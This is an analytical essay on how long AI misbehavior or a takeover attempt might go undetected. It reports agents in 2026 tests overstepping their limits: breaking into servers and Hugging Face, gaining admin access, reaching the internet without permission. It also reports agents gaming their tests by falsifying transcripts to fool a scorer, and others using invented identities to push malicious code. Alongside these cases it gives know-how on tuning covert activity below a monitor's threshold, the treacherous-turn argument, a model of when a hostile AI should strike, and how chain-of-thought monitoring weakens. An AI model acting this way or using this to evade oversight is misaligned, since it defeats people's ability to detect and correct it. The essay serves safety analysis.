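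In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out how far anyone could improve on this trade-off. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, he was the first to develop a theory of the worst case. He allowed one false alarm per γ observations on average and asked how short the average delay could be in the least favorable circumstances. When false alarms are very rare, the answer is roughly:

**Shortest average delay ≈ ln γ / I**

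An alarm that averages one false alarm every γ days needs about ln γ units of evidence to detect a change. If each day's observation provides I units on average, detection takes about (ln γ)/I days. A company that tolerates one false alarm per 1,000 days needs ln 1,000, or about 6.9, units. Collecting them takes about 69 days at 0.1 units a day and about 690 days at 0.01. CUSUM comes as close to this minimum delay as any method can.

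By this rule, reducing false alarms from one per 1,000 days to one per 10,000 makes the detection delay only a third longer. A weaker signal lengthens it much more. When the data follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and only their average shifts, I is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations, so halving the shift quadruples the delay. An AI that sent out half as much extra traffic each day could go unnoticed for four times as long.

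Lorden's rule overestimates the delay when the signal is weak. The weak-signal formulas in Ramtin, Nain and Towsley's *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) give about 37 and 168 days for the two delays, instead of 69 and 690. Very small daily scores rarely add up to much by chance, so the company can set a lower threshold without getting more false alarms. The same formulas give an average delay of about 230 observations in Xie and colleagues' example, so detecting the change after 60 was lucky.

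Working alarms can be much slower than the theoretical limit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) tested how quickly detectors notice that a language model has started making things up. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), the theoretical limit was a delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens when they caught the change, but every detector missed more than two-thirds of the cases. Counting the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin traces much of the gap to detector scores that captured less than a quarter of the information in the data.

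Those detectors were trained on text in which people had marked the made-up passages. There are no such examples of AI takeovers to train on, so the first takeover detectors would probably fall even further short of the limit.

Asking a language model to keep watch doesn't avoid the trade-off either. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), GLM-5.2 read summaries of how an online service was running and said after each day whether the service had changed. In 57% of 46 deployments that later failed, it reported a change before one had happened, so an overseer would soon have learned to ignore its reports. The experimenters hadn't let it reason at length, which may have hurt its performance.

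### Why most alerts would be false

An alarm ends the detection delay, but people with authority still have to believe it. Their doubts may be reasonable even when the alarm is reliable, because real cases are rare.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 anomalies in a company's AI systems is a real sign that the company is losing control, and that a real sign is 20 times more likely to trigger an alert than a harmless anomaly. Before an alert, the odds that an anomaly is a real sign are 1 to 999. By Bayes' rule, an alert raises those odds to 20 to 999, which is a probability of about 2%.

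Suppose that out of 100,000 anomalies, 100 are real and 99,900 are harmless. A monitor that flags 80% of the real ones and 4% of the harmless ones would produce 80 correct alerts and 3,996 false ones. A manager who dismissed every alert as a bug would be right about 98% of the time.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) did this calculation for a small computer site with about 100,000 events a day, two of them real intrusions. If the detector catches both intrusions and raises a false alarm for one harmless event in 1,000, the site gets about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alerts are real. For two-thirds of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to one in 100,000. Studies of power station and paper mill operators suggest that most lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

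More evidence helps quickly if it's independent. With the same numbers, a second independent alert raises the probability from 2% to about 29%, and a third raises it to about 89%. But alerts are often not independent. In the earlier example, the two people who found the closed ticket were judging the same traffic as the manager, so their lack of concern added almost nothing to what the company knew.

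People can act on an alert before they are nearly certain it is real. If the chance that it is real is 2%, a response is worthwhile when the benefit of responding to a real alert is more than 49 times the loss from responding to a false one. Saving the logs and asking an engineer to look easily passes this test. Shutting down a data center might also pass if the alternative were a takeover, but there would be about 49 needless shutdowns for every real case, and the company would probably remove the monitor before it went through that many.

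*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* also accounts for time. In its model, an intelligence analyst who waits learns more but leaves the leader who receives the warning less time to respond. An unlikely attack can justify an early warning if its consequences are severe enough.

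### When the AI chooses how visible to be

The two-rate model treats recognition as a chance event, but an AI trying to avoid recognition could choose how much evidence to give. Ramtin and colleagues studied an adversary who knows how many false alarms the defenders will tolerate and keeps its activity just faint enough to exploit that tolerance. The detection delay can then grow in proportion to γ, the average time between false alarms, instead of to its logarithm, which makes the detector little better than one that raises alarms at random.

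However, hiding also limits what the adversary can do each day. Suppose an AI secretly diverts chips in a data center where the number in use normally varies by about 100 from day to day (one standard deviation). The monitor raises one false alarm per 1,000 days and is tuned to the exact size of the diversion. The weak-signal formulas give these averages:

| Chips diverted at a time | Days until the alarm | Total diverted, in chip-days |
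|---|---|---|
| 45 | 37 | 1,600 |
| 14 | 168 | 2,400 |
| 4.5 | 464 | 2,100 |
| 1.4 | 758 | 1,100 |

The AI ends up with the most computing power by diverting a moderate number of chips. If it diverts fewer, it stays hidden for longer but gets less computing power in total. So if a takeover depends on accumulating a lot of some resource, greater secrecy may lengthen the leverage time L along with the detection delay D. This is much less reassuring if the AI needs only one small step, such as copying a single file. A real monitor would also take longer to detect the diversion, because nobody would know in advance what size of diversion to tune it for.

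Hiding can itself be a clue. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* finds that the Japanese fleet's radio silence before Pearl Harbor carried considerable information, which analysts misread at the time. An AI that deleted its logs might similarly reveal itself if somebody was expecting to see them.

The defenders also have to decide what to measure. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) states that detection is fast when the chosen measure matches the direction of the change, but may have almost no power when it doesn't. For example, a company that monitored its network traffic perfectly could still fail to detect an AI that was winning over its staff.

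### When capability affects both sides

The model also assumes that the time to recognition and the time until leverage lapses are independent. More capable AI could delay recognition by hiding better and also make leverage lapse sooner by needing fewer people. For example, each step up in capability might double the average time to recognition and halve the average time until leverage lapses. With starting averages of two years and eight years, and a one-year response, the chance of success would then fall from 71% to 39% after one step and to 12% after two.

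The doubling is invented, and it would be hard to replace with a measured figure. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to control it, but note that neither quantity has an agreed scale. They also caution that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because people may have started with more control than they needed. Better AI could also help the defenders, if they had a monitor they could trust. But if capability affects both sides as the example supposes, an estimate based on today's systems will be too optimistic about later ones.

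### When there is no normal to compare with

Every method of change detection needs some picture of the data before the change. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, the statistician Yao Xie (2026) proposes alarms for detecting changes in deployed language models, and notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate when AI agents learn or drift. Users also change what they ask for and companies update their models, so a monitor that treats all these changes as suspicious will raise constant false alarms.

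One remedy is to allow for a range of possible "before" and "after" behavior. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) develops a version of CUSUM that does this, though it generally detects changes more slowly than a version built with exact knowledge of both. Another is to let the monitor keep learning what is normal, but Axelsson points out that an attacker can then gradually train it to treat an attack as normal.

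A gradual loss of control could have the same effect without any attacker. If half of the shift had already happened when a company collected its baseline, the monitor could detect only the other half, and by Lorden's rule detection would take four times as long. If nearly all of the shift had already happened, the monitor would detect almost nothing.

Frequent updates make this worse. Xie notes that after a real change in a system's behavior, people may need to suspend the old guarantees and rebuild them. If a company updated its models every two months and its monitor needed a month of data to learn each new model's normal behavior, the monitor would be unreliable half the time. If an AI began misbehaving during that month, the monitor's baseline would include the misbehavior.

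## How long have hidden intrusions and AI incidents gone unnoticed?

For years, security companies have measured how long human intruders stay hidden in computer networks. In 2026, AI developers had to work out how long their own agents had been misbehaving before anyone stopped them. The AI cases also show, more than the human ones do, how long people can see signs of misbehavior without understanding them.

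### Human intruders

Dwell time is how long an intruder stays in a network before being discovered. Mandiant, Google's security consulting arm, calculates the median dwell time every year from the break-ins it investigates. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) put the median at 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before.

That median combines very different kinds of intruders. Criminals who want a ransom have to reveal themselves to collect it. The median was 122 days both for spies, who try to stay hidden, and for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false names. Some intruders who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days on network equipment that ordinary security software doesn't monitor. An AI planning a covert takeover would behave more like a spy than an extortionist, so four months is a better comparison than two weeks.

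Two state operations lasted even longer. Russian spies entered the software company SolarWinds in 2019 and hid a backdoor in an update that about 18,000 customers installed. The security firm FireEye exposed the operation in December 2020, about 15 months after it began, while investigating a break-in at its own systems. Wired later reported that the US Justice Department had noticed strange traffic from a server running the SolarWinds software six months before FireEye's disclosure. The department called in outside experts, who didn't find the backdoor.

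The Chinese group Volt Typhoon hid in the networks of American infrastructure operators, apparently to prepare to disrupt them in a future crisis. In February 2024, US agencies reported that it had kept access to some networks for at least five years. This is perhaps the closest human parallel to an AI that waits for a chance to act, since an intruder who mostly waits leaves few traces.

All these figures leave out the intrusions that nobody has found. Suppose 100 intruders break in and defenders eventually discover 60 of them, half within 14 days. The published median would be 14 days. For all 100 intruders, the median would be roughly the time taken for the 50th-fastest discovery, which could easily be many months. If defenders found fewer than 50, there would be no median, because more than half of the intruders would never be found.

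Long intrusions also enter the statistics late. If a spy broke in last year and stays undetected for five years, no figure published today can include the case. Mandiant (2026) attributes the latest rise in the median to the number of long-hidden intruders among the cases it handled, so a change in who calls Mandiant could change the median even if intruders behaved as before. Investigators can't always tell when an intrusion began. Kutscher notes that companies typically keep logs for only 90 days, so a company that finds a 400-day-old backdoor may have no record of how the intruder got in.

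### From a note to an attack

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training research models on tasks that each agent was supposed to do alone, often without internet access. The agents got software packages from a shared internal server. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, for example because a necessary file was missing. On May 12, an agent with one of these tasks left a note on the server asking other agents for the file. Others found the note and began leaving their own, using the server as a message board.

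In a later technical report, OpenAI reconstructed what followed. ExploitGym, listed in the table, is a test in which agents try to find and exploit weaknesses in software.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | Wrote the first known file of their own to the server | Nothing |
| May 12 | Posted the first message | Nothing |
| May 26 | Reached the internet without permission | Around this date, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
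| June 26 | Gained administrator rights on the server | Nothing |
| June 27 | Probed the research network | OpenAI responders investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| July 4 to 7 | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
| July 8 | Got back online and started a new message board | Nothing |
| July 11 to 13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut them off |
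| July 16 | Kept working inside OpenAI's network | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| July 19 | Broke into more of OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI investigated an alert and began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | Lost their access | OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| July 21 | | OpenAI disclosed its role |

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble three times before the attack on Hugging Face. The team that saw the activity in late May had the most time to act, about six weeks. On June 27, responders traced the network probing to an ExploitGym run and identified the message board. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop.

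The third chance came when the agents crashed the server late on July 4. Responders found unauthorized accounts and other evidence that somebody had taken administrator control. They rebuilt the server, which also wiped the message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people leading the response didn't know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. The tests resumed on July 7, and by the early hours of July 8 agents were on the internet again.

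Agents extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face's systems early on Saturday, July 11. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's report, puts their last action on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut their network access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company didn't yet know which model the system used. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

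On July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving permissions for the package server. About five and a half hours later, responders began stopping the tests. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident.

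### Two weeks to notice, eight to understand

These dates allow a rough measurement of the three delays, taking the first message as the onset.

| Delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (D) | First message, May 12 | A team sees the activity, about May 26 | About 14 days |
| Recognition (A) | That sighting | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, July 20 | About 55 days |
| Response (R) | The link, July 20 | First containment measures, July 20 | Less than a day |

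The total is about 69 days, and recognition took up four-fifths of it. Some of the dates are debatable. Counting from the first file on April 20 would add about three weeks to D. R would be nine days if it lasted until July 29, when OpenAI found and shut down one more version of the research model behind most of the attack. A is long under any reasonable choice of dates unless we ignore everything people saw before July 8, which would make D eleven and a half days and A about one.

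Agents took over the server on June 26 and responders found the evidence on July 5. By dwell time, the security industry's usual measure, OpenAI did fairly well, at nine days compared with Mandiant's median of 14. But dwell time ends when somebody finds the intruder, so it doesn't include the time people then take to understand what they have found.

The staff who let the test continue on June 27 may have had a sensible reason. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an alert about an apparent attack is expected. The late-May team, the on-call staff and the July responders also each knew only part of what had happened. OpenAI wrote that this kind of behavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the accompanying summary that they "should have".

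Hugging Face had a simpler judgment to make, because no outsider should have been running commands on its production servers. It stopped the agents less than two and a half days after they extracted the first secrets. Even so, according to noze's summary, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody combined them in time. Hugging Face's first account says that an AI system that connected such signals flagged the break-in. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the signals late.

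The weekend may have delayed Hugging Face too, since it later changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 also fell on weekends.

Agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems triggered the July 19 alert that exposed the separate attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people noticed the attack on OpenAI's systems because it was so broad, and that this exposed everything else. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have had to wait for Hugging Face to trace the attack. Hugging Face would probably have done so eventually, because its evidence included the name of OpenAI's server.

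### Seventy thousand messages

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new message board between July 8 and 13. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra, whose forecasts of self-sufficient AI appear above, work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

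The agents made little effort to hide any of this from people, but they did try to hide their cheating from the automated scorer, which they expected to read the transcripts of their work and reject answers obtained that way. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries.

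The falsified entries that the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators warn that they could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI wrote that no tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, which OpenAI itself had supplied. But the agents' preparations and written reasoning remained visible even in those transcripts.

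The agents developed this ability within five days of starting the new board, and they were trying to deceive a computer program. An AI with the same ability and a reason to deceive people could lengthen D by falsifying its record, and could lengthen A if investigators then argued about whether to believe it.

The evidence was difficult to read even after everyone knew what to look for. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits to have AI agents analyze the material. They concluded that they couldn't have done the investigation in that time without AI. But their analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. The investigators didn't notice it lying, but they couldn't be confident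 that they would have noticed.

Hugging Face had a similar problem with the 17,600 actions it recovered. Most had failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, from Constellation Research, quotes the company's explanation that the thousands of failures hid the one path that worked. Analyzing the actions with AI took hours instead of days, but only after the company switched models. Anthropic's models refused much of the work because it resembled hacking, so the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers.

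So defenders now depend on AI to recognize what other AI systems are doing. A gets longer when their AI refuses to help or makes mistakes, and it might never end if their AI secretly helped the agents under investigation.

### Would a better monitor have been enough?

OpenAI already had monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it hadn't applied them to these tests. It estimates that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team to the activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

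The breach began early on July 11, so the alarm would have come by early July 10, at least nine days before the actual alarm on July 19. Since the agents had come back online on July 8, D for the July episode would have fallen from eleven and a half days to at most about two.

This estimate is probably too optimistic for the next incident. OpenAI adjusted its monitoring methods after this incident, specifically to catch the kinds of behavior that had occurred in it. The agents also described their plans very openly in their written reasoning, and the monitor would have had much less evidence if they hadn't.

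An earlier alarm also helps only if people act on it. OpenAI received one on June 27, two weeks before the attack, but continued the test. The new monitoring might have produced a clearer alarm that quoted the agents describing what they were doing. OpenAI also now expects staff to pause a run after a severe alert unless they can quickly rule out a real problem. Together, a clearer alarm and this pause rule could have shortened A by far more than the nine days saved on detection.

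Monitoring can also be incomplete. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that only about 75 to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring. That figure describes the system on or before July 21, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, and OpenAI was expanding the system at the time. Agents can still do a great deal in the traffic that isn't monitored. The whole Hugging Face attack, for example, took place in tests that the reasoning monitors didn't cover.

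### Other agents that went unnoticed

Two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced more cases. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had carried out harmful activity against real people and organizations during its tests. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access to see what they could do.

Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes an agent that tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to persuade a real maintainer to approve the code. When somebody pointed out that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

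Anthropic's models had meanwhile broken into the systems of three organizations during tests, and OpenAI disclosed a similar case involving its own models. The evaluation company Irregular had mistakenly given the models internet access in these tests, so the developers, unlike AISI, weren't expecting any activity on the open internet.

Transformer found that detection took weeks or even months in some of these cases and at least several days in all of them, including AISI's tests. The delay in AISI's tests is striking because AISI was running them to learn how the models would behave. The person who pointed out the malicious code was also reacting to the code itself, and didn't need to know that an AI had written it or that several of the people arguing for it were the same AI.

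Some misbehavior is much easier to find. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them on GitHub, a public website where anyone could have come across them.

By the time of the Hugging Face attack, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents had escaped test environments, invented results or tried to cover their tracks. Such behavior has therefore occurred at several companies, but we can't tell how often, because METR's count, like Mandiant's data on break-ins, can include only incidents that somebody noticed.

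### Small rogue deployments

The 44 incidents come from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the most systematic attempt so far to judge what AI agents could do inside AI companies without being caught. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether AI agents could start a rogue deployment that nobody at the company knew about, whether they might try to, and whether existing safeguards would stop them.

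METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* quotes the full report's more precise finding that agents couldn't have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from an active company investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected the agents' ability to do both to grow substantially in the following months.

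The companies had considerable control over what METR could publish. Each could withdraw from the exercise without explanation before approving the release of its information, and could remove private details. However, METR was free to draw its own overall conclusions. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The first message appeared on OpenAI's server about two months after METR's assessment ended, so the incident partly tests METR's judgment. OpenAI had started the agents and knew they were running, so this wasn't quite a rogue deployment, but OpenAI didn't know that hundreds of them were attacking another company together.

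The agents' activity continued after OpenAI took the routine step of rebuilding the server on July 6. Two days later, agents were back online with a new message board. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. So the activity could outlast both the agents and the model that began it.

It didn't survive the company-wide response that started on July 20. This fits METR's judgment well, but that judgment assumes an active investigation, which begins only when somebody with authority suspects a problem. METR's finding is therefore reassuring about R and about finding the remaining agents once the search has begun. It offers little reassurance about A, which was by far the longest delay at OpenAI.

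### Cheating on a test and planning a takeover

OpenAI's agents showed no sign of seeking power over people. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying it believed the entire intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Many already had the answers they needed, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so they had no need to break into another company.

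These agents weren't interested in hiding from people, so the two weeks it took to detect them is a poor guide to how long a covert takeover would go unnoticed. An AI that meant to stay hidden wouldn't post tens of thousands of messages or overload a server until it crashed. It would probably take longer to detect than these agents did, unless monitoring had improved a great deal. Evidence from human intrusions supports this, since the spies in Mandiant's data went undetected about nine times as long as the typical intruder.

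On the other hand, a takeover would require far more than a test answer. The agents would have to gain resources or helpers over a long period, and each step would give people another chance to notice. They would also have to avoid alarming outsiders, since in 48% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, the victim wasn't the first to detect evidence of the break-in. But outsiders would have very little to find if the agents never left the computers of the company running them.

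The recognition delay is more likely to carry over to a takeover attempt. The 55 days OpenAI took to understand its agents didn't depend on the agents' goals. The signs reached different teams, each sign had an ordinary explanation, and the people who could have stopped the tests didn't see the signs together. A takeover attempt could begin with the same signs in the same sort of company. OpenAI's staff would presumably react faster after this incident, and other developers that read about it might too. So 55 days is a better estimate for an organization's first such incident than for its second.

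But experience with cheating agents could also lead people to mistake a more serious problem for cheating. OpenAI wrote that all current frontier language models sometimes exploit loopholes in their tasks. The next team that finds agents passing secret notes can therefore easily explain it as more cheating on a test, and that explanation will usually be right.

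## Would an AI planning a sudden takeover reveal itself first?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't trying to hide from people, but an AI that planned to take power would have a reason to. Some writers on AI risk conclude that people would see no sign of its plan until it was too late to stop it. Whether they are right depends largely on how long such an AI could wait without losing its chance, and AI companies replace their models quickly.

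### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this possibility the "treacherous turn" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI with hostile aims behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down. Once it is strong enough to win, it turns on them. The argument that this would come without warning has four premises:

1. The AI knows that it depends on people.
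2. It expects people to stop it if they see what it is after.
3. It can behave well for as long as it needs to.
4. It moves only when it would win.

If all four are true, good behavior is no evidence of good aims, because a friendly AI and a hostile one would act alike until the takeover. If we start out thinking there is a 10% chance that an AI is hostile, then by Bayes' rule, five years of perfect behavior would leave our estimate at 10%. But if a hostile AI had a 20% chance of slipping up each year, five years without a slip would lower our estimate to about 3.5%. So the argument holds only if a hostile AI would make almost no mistakes.

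Bostrom also described how experience could mislead people. In his scenario, accidents fall for years as each generation of AI gets smarter, so engineers conclude that smarter AI is safer. They keep believing this until they encounter an AI smart enough to have been pretending to be safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the same case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the book's website, argues that a smarter-than-human AI would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it could escape human control. By the time its operators noticed the escape, it could already be running somewhere they couldn't reach.

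The premise about dependence is the easiest to accept, because an AI that could plan a takeover could presumably work out what it runs on. Models learn from text that describes data centers, power plants and off switches.

It is less clear that an AI would expect people to stop it. *If Anyone Builds It* itself criticizes companies for dismissing each case in which they saw AIs planning to steal their own weights (the file of numbers that makes up a model), on grounds such as the AI being too incompetent to succeed or the test being too contrived. An AI that expected this reaction would have less reason to be careful. People would then detect plenty of signs but explain them away instead of recognizing the danger. OpenAI's agents behaved a little like this, hiding their cheating from the scorer but hardly at all from people.

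### Ways to slip up

An AI that waits until it can win has to judge its own strength correctly, and the first AIs to attempt a takeover might not. Suppose 20 different AI systems have hostile aims, and each has a 10% chance of overestimating itself badly enough to try and fail. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. That failed attempt would warn people even if the other systems were still waiting. This estimate assumes that the systems make errors independently, whereas 20 copies of one model would probably all make the same misjudgment or all avoid it.

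In 2026, clumsy misbehavior did come first, but Transformer found that people took days to months to notice it. Catching the clumsy cases may also leave the careful ones in place. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave three lectures on takeover risk in November, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). According to the introduction to the lectures, models that developers penalize for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A company that trains a model until it stops misbehaving can't easily tell whether the model has lost the aim behind the misbehavior or only become more careful.

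Preparing for a takeover could also expose an AI. If it needed money, chips and human helpers, it would leave invoices and electricity bills, and the helpers might talk. But how much it needs depends on what it already has. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay in a MIRI series whose pieces represent only their authors' views, argues that the first dangerous AI will almost by definition be the best one available, and that companies will already have given the best one control of much of the economy. It concludes that such an AI wouldn't need to seize anything.

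The leverage time L counts from onset, which here is the AI's first hostile step. An AI that waits while companies hand it more work hasn't yet begun to escape anyone's control, so even if it waits for years, L might be only days.

A takeover plan should be harder to keep secret when more copies of an AI know about it. Suppose each copy has a one in 10,000 chance per year of giving the plan away. With 1,200 copies, about the number of agents that used OpenAI's secret message board in July, the chance that at least one gives it away is about 11% a year. With a million copies, it is practically certain that at least one will.

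Members of a human conspiracy have different loyalties and fears, but copies of a model share the same training, so they may all be discreet or all be indiscreet. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that risked their own test scores because the results might help the group. These agents were loyal to the group but not discreet. Other agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems left roughly 18,000 posts on a German programmers' wiki, under more than 3,700 invented identities. Copies that never communicated would leave no posts, but they would all have to pick the same moment to act independently.

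A hostile AI might also have to evade other AIs, since companies now commonly use one model to monitor another. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by the UK's AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of rule-breaking by the earlier GPT-6 Astra and missed 19% of the violations. If misses were independent, a model that broke the rules five times would go undetected about once in 4,000 tries.

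But AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, so a trick that got past the monitor once might get past it every time. The monitor also did worse when it saw the other model's full written reasoning along with its actions, missing 51% of the violations. OpenAI doesn't explain why in its documentation, but a plausible excuse can persuade an AI reviewer much as it can a human.

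### How long would it pay to wait?

The premise that an AI moves only when it would win assumes that it can wait that long. Suppose the AI cares only about whether its takeover succeeds. Let p(t) be its chance of success if it moves at time t, and let h be the yearly rate at which people discover or replace it. The chance that it is still in place at time t is e^(−ht). Its overall chance, if it plans to wait until t, is therefore p(t) × e^(−ht), which keeps rising as long as:

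**p′/p > h**

Here p′ is the rate at which p, the AI's chance of success, grows. The AI is better off waiting while p grows faster, in percentage terms, than h, the yearly risk of losing the opportunity altogether. If p would rise from 10% to 12% over the next year, it would grow by about a fifth, so the AI should wait if h is 0.05 and move now if h is 0.4.

In an invented example, an AI's chance of taking over after t years is p(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10), which is zero today, about 50% after 7 years and about 90% after 23. The table gives the best time for the AI to try under different amounts of pressure.

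| Average time until people discover or replace it | Best time to move | Chance of success when it moves | Overall chance, counting the risk of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | After 24 years | 91% | 72% |
| 10 years | After 7 years | 50% | 25% |
| 2 years | After 22 months | 17% | 7% |
| 6 months | After 6 months | 5% | 2% |

Only an AI under very little pressure waits until it would probably win. One that expects to last six months attempts a takeover with a 5% chance of success, and in the other 95% of cases people probably see the attempt fail. Pressure therefore makes the danger visible but doesn't remove it. If companies used 20 such models one after another and learned nothing from the failures, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64%.

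The formula leaves out what the AI would lose if a takeover failed. An AI that got some of what it wanted by working for people would have a reason not to risk that loss, and might never attempt a takeover.

Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that because an AI doesn't age, it could spend decades gathering resources and trust until people depended on it too heavily to resist. But it could be discovered or replaced while it waits. Suppose its chance of success is 10% today and will be 90% in thirty years. Waiting the full thirty years beats moving now only if h, the yearly rate of discovery or replacement, stays below about 0.07, which means an average of at least 14 years before either happens.

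No leading model is secure against being replaced. GPT-5.6 Sol was new in July 2026, and by early December OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra. MIRI observes in an essay that most organizations switch whenever a better model appears, and that AI itself is making the switch cheaper. It also argues that AI as a whole will soon be too useful to give up, but that wouldn't protect any particular model.

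A hostile AI has even less reason to wait if another company's AI might take over first, or if better security will soon make a takeover harder.

Yampolskiy's patient AI becomes more plausible if its successors share its goals. Bostrom pointed out that an AI might accept being replaced if it expected the next system to pursue similar goals. Replacement would then no longer count toward h, leaving only the risk of discovery. Companies tend to train successive models in similar ways, so they could unknowingly pass on the same hidden aim. An AI that helped train its successor might pass it on deliberately.

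A single model therefore seems unlikely to wait for decades, but a line of models with a common aim might. Whether they would wait depends almost entirely on the risk of discovery.

### Can people read its plans?

An AI that has done nothing hostile could still reveal a plan if people could see what it was thinking. Leading models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. The chain of thought would expose a plan as long as the model can't think hard without writing and can't choose what to leave out. Both conditions weakened during 2026.

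Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes an OpenAI-led study of how well 13 models could change their written reasoning when told to. The models succeeded in only 0.1% to about 15% of cases. Later in the year, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on more than 13,000 tasks of this kind. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra succeeded in 61% of cases when the reasoning was of moderate length, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

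AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced a report, based on 25 expert interviews, on how oversight could degrade. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) confirmed that several of the properties oversight relies on were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

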